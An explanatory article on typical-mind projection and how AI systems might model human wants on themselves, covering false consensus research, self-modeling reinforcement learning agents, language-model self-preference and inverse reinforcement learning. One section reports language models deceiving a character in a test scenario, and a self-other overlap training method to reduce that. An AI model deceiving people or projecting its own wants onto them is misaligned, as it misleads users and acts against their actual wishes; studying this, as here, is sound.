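# Typical-mind projection when an AI models what humans want

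## What is typical-mind projection, and when is it a mistake?

Typical-mind projection means modeling someone else's reasoning, values or feelings on one's own without correcting enough for the differences. Most writing on it concerns people and uses the name "typical mind fallacy". But any reasoner that has to guess what others want can make the same error, and an AI that advises people or acts for them often has to guess, because people seldom say everything they want.

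Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to book his flight home for his mother's seventieth birthday. A direct flight costs £240. A route with a tight connection costs £150, but one traveller in ten misses the connection and pays another £300 for a new ticket. The assistant compares the two by expected value, which is the sum of an option's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The connecting route costs £150 + 0.1 × £300 = £180 on average, which is £60 less than the direct flight. The assistant books it and tells the man he will be pleased. He is not, because he would happily have paid £60 to stop thinking about the connection, and the one thing he cannot accept is arriving after the dinner. The assistant's arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumed that he would choose the way it would.

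A preference here is a ranking. The man prefers the direct flight if he would pick it with both options in front of him. Economists also assign each outcome a number, called a utility, to record how much a person wants it. Utilities can explain the man's choice without assuming that he got the arithmetic wrong. If missing the dinner is as bad for him as losing £2,000, the connecting route has an expected cost of £150 + 0.1 × £2,300 = £380, which makes the direct flight the better deal. So the assistant may have been wrong about how he reasons, or only about what he values, and we can't tell which from the booking alone.

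Today such an assistant would be a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next and that writes by making one prediction after another. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In the man's case, the assistant lacked what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or feels, including where this differs from one's own state. A reasoner with a good theory of mind may still start from its own state, but it then corrects for how the other person differs.

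### From Galton's breakfast table to the "typical mind fallacy"

Francis Galton ran into this error while studying mental imagery. In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), he asked people to think of their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning and to report how bright, sharp and coloured the picture in their mind was. He started with scientists because he expected them to give the most accurate answers. To his astonishment, most of them protested that they had no such pictures and thought him fanciful for supposing that anyone did. One wrote that seeing a scene with his "mind's eye" was only a figure of speech. People Galton met in general society told him that they did see such pictures, and they were surprised that he doubted it.

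He then ranked the written answers of 100 men by the vividness they described. The man in fifth place saw every object on the table as brightly as in the actual scene, while the man in hundredth place remembered the table but did not see it. People at both ends had assumed that everyone else was like them, and so had Galton, who thought everybody meant the same thing by "mental imagery" as he did. He admitted that his sample was not a census, and a later paper, *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery*, disputes his further conclusion that scientists as a class have feeble imagery. His lasting result was the spread between individuals. James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, wrote that until very recently all philosophers had supposed there was "a typical human mind which all individual minds were like", and that Galton's and similar findings showed how false this was.

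The modern name, "typical mind fallacy", reached a wide readership through Scott Alexander's blog post *Generalizing From One Example* (2009). Alexander credits the term to his old professor David Berman, who used it for the belief that everyone's mind has the same structure as one's own. Alexander extended the idea to personality and habit. He cannot sleep or study through noise, and a noisy housemate told him he was being oversensitive; she needed the house neat, and he told her to mellow out. When he became a schoolteacher, he tried the creative lessons he would have loved as a pupil, but they fell flat, and teaching close to the kind he had hated worked. These are one man's anecdotes, but they suggest, as Galton's survey also hints, that the error is hard to notice from the inside. The person making it tends to see the other as difficult or confused rather than as having a different mind.

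Typical-mind projection is easy to confuse with two related errors. Anthropomorphism is ascribing human traits to things that are not human, as when someone decides that a robot vacuum cleaner is sulking. She may well have decided this by asking how she would feel in its place, in which case she is also projecting. An AI that projects onto people does the reverse, ascribing its own traits to humans. The mind projection fallacy, a term from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is mistaking a fact about one's own state of mind for a fact about the world, and it need not involve a second mind. For example, a card player who cannot predict the next card commits it by concluding that the order of the deck is undecided, when the order has been fixed since the shuffle.

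The opposite error to projection is believing that nobody else has thoughts like one's own. *Typical Mind Fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, calls this the atypical mind fallacy. A reasoner that discarded everything it knew about itself could make this mistake.

### The false consensus effect

Experiments on projection became popular in the 1970s. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, the Stanford psychologists Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board. Half the students were given a board that read "Eat at Joe's", and the other half one that read "Repent". Each student chose in private whether to do it, then estimated what percentage of others would agree.

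| Message on the board | Students who agreed | Agreement estimated by those who agreed | Agreement estimated by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Repent | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Each group thought that a clear majority would do as it had done. This is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view or make a choice estimate it to be more common than other people do. The definition compares the groups' estimates because people can show the effect without overestimating how common their own choice is. In the table, students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" board underestimated how many others would agree by about nine points, but they still gave a much higher figure than the students who refused.

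Ross and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in 320 students who each read one of four short stories ending in a choice, such as whether to sign a release letting a supermarket use a filmed remark in a commercial. Those who would have signed put the share of signers at 75.6%, and those who would have refused put it at 57.3%. The gap averaged 17 points across the four stories. The students also rated the character of people who chose each way, and they tended to draw relatively stronger conclusions about those who chose differently from themselves. A student who would never wear the sandwich board would see someone who does as unusual. Alexander and his noisy housemate had made much the same inference about each other.

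Later work has repeatedly confirmed the effect. In *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári describe a 1985 meta-analysis that pooled 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect. They also cite a 2024 study of lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites, whose perceptions of public opinion followed their own opinions even though knowing about the public is part of their work.

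### When looking inward is good evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the students in the sandwich-board experiment might have been doing sensible statistics. A person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, which is better than no sample. Dawes (1999) later added that correlation is symmetric, so if the overall frequency of a behaviour is evidence about an individual, then an individual's behaviour is evidence about the overall frequency, whether or not that individual is oneself.

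The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let θ be the share of people who prefer A to B, and suppose a reasoner knows nothing about θ, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). Its estimate that a randomly chosen person prefers A is then 1/2. Now it learns that one randomly chosen person does prefer A. Bayes's rule says to give each value of θ more weight in proportion to how strongly that value predicted the observation, so the flat density 1 becomes 2θ. The new estimate is the average of θ under the new weights:

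∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, make the same argument with chips. In their example, 101 urns each hold 100 chips, with no blue chips in the first urn, 1 in the second, and so on up to 100 in the last. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a blue chip. The probability that they picked the urn with 80 blue chips rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158, the probability that they picked the urn with none drops to zero, and the chance that another draw from the same urn comes up blue rises from 0.50 to 0.67. More generally, if k out of n people sampled prefer A, the estimated share of the population that prefers A is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

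Someone who prefers A, and has only their own preference as evidence, should estimate that 2/3 of people prefer A, while someone in the same position who prefers B should estimate 1/3. Their estimates differ by 33 points, though neither person has made a mistake. In the sandwich-board experiment, the two groups' estimates differed by 29 points.

The calculation also explains why the effect might vary by topic. When Ross and colleagues questioned students on 34 personal matters, the gaps were widest for political expectations. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade thought 63% of their peers agreed, while students who did not expect one thought 35% did. Students who played tennis every week estimated that 33% of their peers did too, and the others estimated 30%. The difference may arise because students can see who plays tennis but have much less evidence of what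 their peers expect about the Supreme Court, so their own opinion makes up more of the evidence they have. This is a guess, since the experiment did not measure what students had observed.

When a reasoner has evidence about many other people, it should give its own case very little weight. If it has met 20 people and 10 prefer A, the estimate is 11/22, or 50%. Counting itself as one more person who prefers A raises the estimate to 12/23, or 52%. Real people give their own case far too much weight. Krueger and Clement had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimate what percentage of participants had agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined meeting one, then three, then 20 randomly chosen participants, all of whom had agreed. By the formula, their final estimates should have been around 95%, with students who would have worn the sign themselves four or five points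 above those who would not. Instead, those who would have worn it reached 67% and those who would not reached 52%. Both groups gave too little weight to the 20 participants, and the gap of about 15 points between the groups was roughly three times what one extra observation could justify.

Warnings did not help much either. In another of their experiments, 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory. Some first read an explanation of the bias, some saw the true percentage after every guess, and some got both. The students kept overestimating agreement with the statements they endorsed, relative to those they did not. This test is stricter than the one in the sandwich-board study because it compares estimates with the true percentages, and so counts only projection that makes the estimates worse.

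People can sometimes predict what others think more accurately by projecting more. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their own spouse, and calculated how much weight each predictor should have given to their own attitudes. The share who had projected too much was 63% for consumers, 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Across the whole experiment, 65% of people would have predicted better by giving their own attitudes more weight, largely because they had trouble finding and using other information about the person. How much projection is too much depends on how similar the predictor is to the other person and on what else the predictor knows.

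Likeness is where an AI's position differs from a student's. The step from 1/2 to 2/3 assumes that the observed preference comes from a random member of the population. A Stanford student guessing about Stanford students can more or less assume that of himself. An AI guessing about people cannot. Let q be the probability, once the AI has noted its own preference for A, that this preference is as good as a random draw from the human population. With probability q the right estimate is 2/3. With probability 1 − q the AI's preference carries no information about people, and the estimate stays at 1/2. Altogether:

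q · 2/3 + (1 − q) · 1/2 = 1/2 + q/6.

If q is 1, the AI can reason just as the student does. If q is one half, its own preference should move its estimate from 50% to 58%, and if q is one tenth, to less than 52%. An AI that is unlike humans can learn little about them from its own preferences. Consulting a thousand copies of the same system doesn't help, because their agreement still amounts to roughly one observation.

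The right value of q for a language model is unclear. These systems learned from human writing, so zero seems too low. The value probably also varies with the question. A model's liking for clear explanations may well be one that many writers share. But its indifference to reading the same contract nine times is no evidence of how patient a tired tenant would be. An AI system also seldom has to rely on its own case, because it has usually seen a great deal of evidence about what people choose. By the (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula, that evidence should far outweigh its own case even if q were 1. Projection becomes a mistake when the reasoner gives its own case more weight than is justified by its likeness to the other person and the shortage of better evidence.

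### What a reasoner can project

The oldest example is assuming that other people reason the way you do. Galton's scientists thought without pictures and assumed that other people did too. An AI system that compares options by expected value might predict that people do the same, though many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A language model that lists every consideration in its chain of thought might assume that a shopper has considered every jar on the shelf, and so mistake a hurried choice for a firm preference.

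Projection is less reliable for values and tastes, because two people can reason in the same way and still want different things. According to the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect*, more than 70% of marketers project their own preferences onto consumers. Setting those preferences aside helped marketers who were sure of their tastes but backfired for those who were unsure. People also don't project everything about themselves. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* contrasts false consensus with false uniqueness, in which people underestimate how many others share their talents and good deeds. The same person can overestimate how many people share his politics and underestimate how many are as honest as he is. Researchers have since looked for false consensus in language models too.

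Knowledge and feelings belong together because the reasoner may have either when the other person does not. People who project their knowledge overestimate what others know because they know it themselves, an error called the curse of knowledge. Brett Pelham, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes a study of an old television game show whose contestants guessed what percentage of the studio audience could answer a trivia question. Contestants who knew the answer guessed too high, especially when few others knew it, even though accurate guesses won them money.

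People can mispredict someone else's feelings because they mispredict their own. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, argue from two experiments that people predict someone's choice in an emotional situation in two steps. They first predict what they themselves would prefer and do in that situation, and then adjust for how the other person differs. Someone sitting calmly at a desk may misjudge how frightened he would be on a stage. If he does, his prediction of another person's fear starts from that error, and can be wrong even if he judges the differences between them correctly.

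## How could a machine come to use itself as its model of a person?

A machine could come to model people on itself in three ways. Its designers could build it to do so, because an agent can easily use its own experience to guess about others. A language model could do so without anyone intending it, because the same machinery produces both its own answers and its predictions about people. Or the designers could build in the assumption that people choose as an ideal agent would, and the machine may resemble that ideal agent more than any person does.

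### Agents built to consult themselves

The deliberate versions come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers often test such agents in gridworlds, simulated boards of squares. An agent that shares a board with others does better if it has information about their goals, but it usually can't observe those goals or the others' rewards.

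*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent infers another player's goal by searching for the goal that would have made the agent itself act as that player did. The agent has a policy network, a neural network that takes in the board, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and gives a probability for each possible move. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the guess, leaving the network unchanged, until the network gives a high probability to the move the other player actually made.

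In one test, two players collected coins of three colours. Each player had a private colour, and both earned reward for coins of either player's colour and lost reward for coins of the third. Agents using Self Other-Modeling learned to collect more coins of their partner's colour than of the harmful one. Agents using other methods collected both equally, even when they could predict about half of their partner's moves. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, agents using Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of matches against agents using those other methods. Across three games, they settled on the right guess about the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

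But the other players were agents of the same design, trained on the same game. Raileanu and colleagues assumed that the other player is "just like the self" and left cases that depart from this assumption for future work. Their third game suggests that the assumption matters. One player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through. The method could work only because each agent had learned both roles, and its lead over the other methods was smaller in this game. An AI that models people will often have to predict someone in a role it has never played.

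Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, borrowed the agent's values instead. Their agent learns a Q-value for each move in each situation, which is the total reward it expects if it makes that move and carries on from there. After every move, the program constructs a board on which the agent and its neighbour have traded places, and finds the best Q-value the agent would have in the neighbour's position. That number stands in for how well the neighbour is doing. The agent then learns to maximise a weighted average:

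β · (own value) + (1 − β) · γ · (best own Q-value after the swap).

Here β is the agent's selfishness, from 0 to 1, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the first experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often. But they also learned more slowly and survived for less time, because a robot that injured the cat got rid of the only danger in the room. In the second experiment, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth 0.1 less than the one before. They shared the rewards most evenly when β was 0.5. Both experiments suited the method because collisions were bad for the robot and the cat, and the human valued batteries exactly as the robot did.

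Self Other-Modeling allows the other agent to have a different goal from the learner's but assumes that both pursue goals in the same way. Empathic Deep Q-Learning assumes that the other agent gets the same rewards as the learner, and doesn't check this against the other agent's behaviour. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledged that rewards can differ. A robot may earn reward by plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not, and two people may disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious. They thought it more reasonable for the learner to imagine itself in the other agent's place when the issue is physical harm, which is bad for most agents with bodies.

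### A robot, a cat and two doors

Their remark about the wall socket can be worked through with a small example. Suppose a cat sits in the middle of a row of five squares, with a charging socket at the left end and a food bowl at the right end. A closed door stands on each side of the cat. The robot is outside the row and can open one door, at a penalty of 1. It has learned that reaching a socket is worth 10 and reaching a bowl is worth nothing. For the cat, these values are reversed. Let β be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

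To score the left door, the robot puts itself in the cat's square. The socket is two moves away, and the one-move delay shrinks its value from 10 to 9. Behind the right door the robot finds only a bowl, worth 0. The scores are:

- Left door: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 3.55
- Right door: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = −0.5
- Neither door: 0

The robot opens the left door, which lets the cat reach a socket it has no use for. With the cat's real values, the right door would have scored 3.55 and the left −0.5. Making the robot less selfish doesn't help, because the more weight it gives to the cat's welfare, the more it will sacrifice to open the wrong door. When the robot is more selfish (β = 0.9), it scores the left door at −0.09 and leaves both doors shut, but at β = 0 it scores the left door at 8.1.

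Suppose both doors are open and the robot sees the cat step right. A robot using Empathic Deep Q-Learning would learn nothing from this, but one using Self Other-Modeling could, if it had practised heading for both sockets and bowls. If its own network steps right 95% of the time when the goal is the bowl and 5% of the time when the goal is the socket, it will treat the cat's step as 19 times as likely if the cat wants the bowl as if it wants the socket. But if the cat first goes left to avoid a noisy fridge, the same robot will conclude that the cat wants the socket, because the robot itself would never take a detour to avoid noise.

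### What happens when rewards differ

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) tries to drop the assumption of shared rewards while still using the learner's own values as the measure. It adds a second neural network, the Imagination Network, which redraws the board the other agent saw until the learner's own Q-values would recommend the move the other agent made. In the paper's example, the learner collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. When the other agent goes left towards a red pellet, the network redraws that pellet as green, and the learner can use its own value for a green pellet in that spot. In the cat's case, the network could learn to redraw the bowl as a socket, and the right door would then get the high score.

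The designers train the network to match the other agent's moves while changing the board as little as possible. If they put nearly all the weight on leaving the board unchanged, the learner attributes its own rewards to the other agent. Putting more weight on matching the observed moves reduces this typical-mind projection.

Senadeera and colleagues tested the system in four games. In two, the learner could open a door for the other agent at a small loss to itself, and in the other two it could earn reward by harming the other agent. In the games with harm, learners using EMOTE did less harm than selfish learners or learners using an earlier method that inferred the other agent's rewards without reference to their own. In one of these games, EMOTE detected that the other agent got negative reward from being harmed, and the earlier method did not. So a learner's own values can improve its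 model of an agent with different tastes, but only if those tastes have counterparts in its own. The method also puts the other agent's values on the learner's own scale. Senadeera and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the two agents' values easier to combine. But it means that the robot would still project how much the cat wants something, even after correcting for what the cat wants. It would take the bowl to be worth about 10 to the cat because a socket is worth 10 to the robot, however hungry the cat was.

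*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes an experiment in which each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. The agent uses these estimates to compute a "social preference", a part of its objective that depends on how others are doing. For example, this part might penalise gaps between the agent's earnings and theirs.

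The self-referenced approach worked well when all agents had the same reward function. In one game, some agents had to give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever so that others could leave and collect 10. Five ordinary learners earned nothing, while the best self-referenced groups reached the maximum total of 17. In another game, agents had to clean a river for no reward so that apples would grow, and self-referenced groups produced about as much as groups that could see each other's true rewards. In a third game, agents had to leave apples unpicked so that more would grow, and self-referenced groups did worse than groups that could see true rewards.

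Mohamed and colleagues then changed the river game so that two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Self-referenced agents could not detect this, yet their groups still shared the proceeds more evenly. With the penalty on gaps, the poorest agent earned 224, against 117 in groups that saw the true rewards. This result supports projecting less than it seems to, because even the agents that could see who valued apples more did not leave those agents more apples, so being unable to see the difference did no harm. Mohamed and colleagues say their test therefore can't show whether judging others by its own values would mislead an agent that would otherwise have acted on the difference. All five agents also liked apples, whereas the robot was wrong about what the cat wanted in the first place. Mohamed and colleagues accept that their method can't handle agents whose rewards come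 from different events.

An agent can also model someone correctly without caring about them. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) built agents on active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects to produce outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and its partner earns 0. Each agent models its partner with a copy of its own basic structure, but uses the partner's moves to estimate the copy's settings, including how readily the partner cooperates and how much the partner cares about others. A separate number, λ, sets how much the agent itself cares about the partner's payoff.

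Pairs that modeled each other but had λ = 0 almost never both cooperated, while pairs with λ = 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, the λ = 0 agent exploited it and earned about 5 points more per round. Against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly, so it wasn't assuming that its partner was as kind as itself. It still cooperated in at least 97% of rounds, and lost, because nothing in its design let it care less about a partner that did not care back. These agents had an easier task than an AI that advises people, since the program gave them the partner's actual payoffs and the models were similar. Still, they show that an agent can start from a copy of itself without projecting, as long as it estimates the settings that might differ.

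### One network for itself and for everyone else

A language model could come to use itself as its model of a person without anyone designing it to. It uses the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, whether it is asked which flight it would choose or which flight a nervous traveller would choose. If training has given the model a tendency to compare options by expected value, that tendency could carry over into its predictions about the traveller.

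A language model uses the same weights to answer for itself and to predict what someone else wants, but it doesn't have to give the same answer in both cases. It has learned from the writing of many kinds of people and can write plausibly as a teenager or a judge. The risk is that, even when given a description of a person, it stays too close to the answer it would give for itself.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction between "me" and "not me" strongly influences what these models write. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments on eight widely used models. In the basic task, a model got a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. When tested on the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each favoured its own name in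 87–98% of answers.

When Lehr and colleagues accessed GPT-4o through its API, the preference vanished. The website's hidden instructions identify the model, and without them it often failed to identify itself. Adding one line that identified it as ChatGPT brought the preference for GPT over Gemini back to 94%, while a line falsely identifying it as Gemini cut that figure to 0.2%. The effect also appeared in practical advice, when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates and software. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave higher marks to the option linked to the model they had been told they were. The differences were often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and an instruction to be neutral barely reduced them.

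Lehr and colleagues suggest that some internal representation of "I" or "me" has become a "cognitive reference point" for these models. That makes projection more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. The experiments measured how much a model favours itself, and a reasoner can favour itself while knowing that others want different things. The preference also followed whatever name the prompt supplied, which looks more like a general link between "me" and "good" than a fixed set of tastes that a model could attribute to people. A test for projection would have to compare a model's own choices with its predictions of human choices. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

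### Training a model to treat others as itself

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety technique that deliberately brings a model's representations of itself and of others closer together to make it less deceptive. The idea comes from neuroscience studies that found that people who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between their neural responses to their own distress and to other people's. A model has no reason to deceive itself, so if it processes another person much as it processes itself, it may stop deceiving that person too.

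The training uses pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, "you" are planning to steal an object and are asked which room you would point out to yourself. The other replaces you with a burglar named Bob. For each prompt, the program records the model's internal activity at one layer of the network. It then computes the average squared difference between the two recordings and adjusts the weights to shrink it. In the test scenario, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. If Bob asks and the model points him to the room with the cheap object, that counts as deception. A separate test checks whether the model can still tell Bob's beliefs from its own when the two have seen the same object in different places.

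| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after | Correct about where Bob thinks the object is, before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% | 100% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training carried over to some new stories, but in one about a treasure hunt, Mistral still deceived the other character nearly every time.

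A model trained in this way may start to give people what it would want for itself. This can't go wrong in the burglar story, because Bob and the model want the same object. It can go wrong for the man flying home for his mother's birthday, because an assistant that treated his choice as its own could honestly tell him to take the connecting flight. A model can be honest and still project its own wants onto people, so a fall in deception doesn't show that it understands them better.

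Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks need a distinction between self and other. In a separate experiment with simulated agents, they added a penalty for moving away from the agent's earlier behaviour. With the language models they used no such penalty and relied on adjusting a single layer with narrow prompts. The results on Bob's beliefs are somewhat reassuring, but they concern where he thinks an object is, not what he likes. The only model that lost accuracy on that test also showed the largest drop in deception, though with only three models this may be a coincidence.

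Carauleanu and colleagues propose an extension that would increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and of the user's, which they hope would bring the AI's goals closer to human values. But the squared difference between the two representations shrinks whichever one moves. The model could come to want what the user wants, or to represent the user as wanting what it wants, and the measure of overlap would look equally good in both cases. Carauleanu and colleagues say the extension would need careful balancing for tasks that depend on distinguishing self from other. A useful check would be whether the model still predicts the choices of users whose tastes differ from its own.

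### Assuming that people choose ideally

A machine can also form a model of people that resembles itself without using itself as a reference. To infer what people want from what they do, it needs some assumption about how wants lead to choices, and the simplest is that people do what is best for them, or nearly so. Raileanu and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is close to optimal.

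Suppose the assistant sees the man choose the direct flight at £240 over the connecting one. If it assumes that he minimises expected cost, it has to conclude that missing the dinner would be at least as bad for him as losing £600, because £150 + 0.1 × (£300 + £600) = £240. That may be right, but if he chose the direct flight because he hates worrying about connections, the assistant has learned something false about how much he values being on time and may overspend on his punctuality for years. The designer chose the assumption, perhaps only to make the mathematics easier. But an assistant that compares options by expected value now expects the man to do so too, just as it would if it had used itself as the model.

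## What goes wrong when an AI infers wants by assuming people choose rationally?

An AI that assumes people choose rationally will mistake some of their errors for preferences. If someone keeps doing something she regrets, the AI concludes that she likes it and becomes more confident each time she repeats it. It can make this mistake even if its calculations are correct and it has unlimited data.

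### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function behind someone's behaviour, which gives a number to each outcome. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for this in 2000. It might help explain how people and animals learn, and it might supply the reward function for a machine that has to do a job well. A reward function can also apply to situations that the recorded behaviour doesn't cover. For example, a car that has learned how a driver trades speed against safety can apply this on roads the driver never took.

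A single slip contradicts the assumption that people always pick the best option. Most researchers therefore use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better options:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is the option's value to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all the options gives the probabilities. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person chooses the best option more consistently. People in this model make only random mistakes, so as long as β is above 0, they are never more likely to pick a worse option than a better one.

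### The smoker and the observer

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to smoke a cigarette. Smoking gives her +2 in enjoyment now and −3 in harm later, and not smoking gives her 0. The cigarette's considered value, meaning what it is worth to her on reflection, is 2 − 3 = −1. But in the moment she gives later costs only a fifth of their weight, so the cigarette feels worth 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = +1.4. With β = 1, the probability that she smokes it is

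e^1.4 / (e^1.4 + e^0) = 4.06 / 5.06 ≈ 80%.

The observer is an AI that gives later harms their full weight and assumes that she does too. It sees her smoke four times out of five and calculates the value that would produce those odds. With β = 1, this is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about +1.4. That number measures how the cigarette feels to her in the moment, but the observer takes it for what she wants. The value should be negative, so an assistant that acted on this estimate would keep her supplied with cigarettes against her wishes.

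More data of the same kind makes the error worse. Suppose the observer is initially undecided about whether the cigarette is worth +1.4 or −1 to her. An unbiased person who valued it at −1 would smoke only 27% of the time. After she chooses to smoke 16 times out of 20, the observer puts the odds in favour of +1.4 at about 210,000 to one.

The observer cannot detect the error from her behaviour, because a value of +1.4 predicts it perfectly. Researchers call a mismatch between how a model assumes people choose and how they actually choose misspecification. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a misspecified method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Wrong assumptions about attention can cause the same problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025)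 describes simulated drivers with limited attention who pass cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they notice everything, so the researchers let it add a bonus for driving over ice to fit their behaviour. The method could then infer that a driver who had not seen the ice liked driving over it.

### How a known bias can help

The observer could do much better if it knew about her bias. It would then read her 80% as

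(enjoyment now) + 0.2 × (effect later) = 1.4.

This is one equation with two unknowns. It fits +2 and −3, but also +1.4 and no later harm. Suppose she also decides each evening whether to have a cigarette the next day, and she gives everything that isn't immediate a weight of 0.2. Both the enjoyment and the harm are now in the future, so the cigarette feels worth 0.2 × (2 − 3) = −0.2, and she chooses it 45% of the time. That gives a second equation, and the observer can solve the pair to get +2 and −3. This works because her bias makes her choose differently in the two situations. An unbiased person with the same values would choose the cigarette 27% of the time in both, so the observer could learn that the total was −1, but not how it divided into enjoyment and harm.

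Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this happens widely. They used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function to check the answer. They began with the Bellman equation, the standard formula for working out how good a move is from the rewards that follow it, and altered one part at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect chooser, including short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse and noisy ones. In 20 small random environments, the observer had to work out which of 64 reward functions the simulated person had. When it knew exactly how the person chose, every kind except one, a bias based on how people perceive gains and losses, had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with a perfectly rational person.

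Their driving experiment shows why. A simulated driver merged into traffic, and the observer had to identify which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever reward function they had, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half of what there was to learn, because those who cared a great deal about speed went off the road to overtake and the rest merged.

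Chan and colleagues then stopped telling the observer about the bias and had it treat everyone as Boltzmann-rational. This made its inferences worse by far more than any difference between biases did. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. For example, an observer that had never seen the smoker would think the cigarette equally likely to be good or bad for her, which is much closer to the truth than odds of 210,000 to one in the wrong direction.

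In many of the simulations, though, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Suppose the observer knows that the smoker's enjoyment is +2 but thinks she gives later costs a weight of 0.25. It infers a later harm of −2.4 and a total of −0.4, which at least has the right sign. If it thinks the weight is 0.4, it infers a harm of −1.5 and a total of +0.5, which has the wrong sign again.

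These results come from small simulated worlds in which each person had a single, simple bias. Real people have many biases, and the way they choose changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for estimating people's errors assume that a person always chooses in the same way. That assumption fails for a smoker who is only now finding out what cigarettes do to her lungs.

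### Which errors the assumption can survive

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) worked out mathematically how wrong an observer's assumption about how people choose can be before its conclusions go wrong. They first examined when the observer would still identify the person's best course of action. Assuming perfect choice leaves no room for error. The Boltzmann-rational model allows much more error. It works for anyone who picks the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen.

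The smoker falls outside this group because she picks the worse option 80% of the time. If she had smoked on 40% of occasions, the observer would have misjudged how much better off she was without cigarettes, but would still have known that she was better off. An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model can therefore tell which option is better for a person who often makes the wrong choice, as long as she doesn't make that same wrong choice more than half the time.

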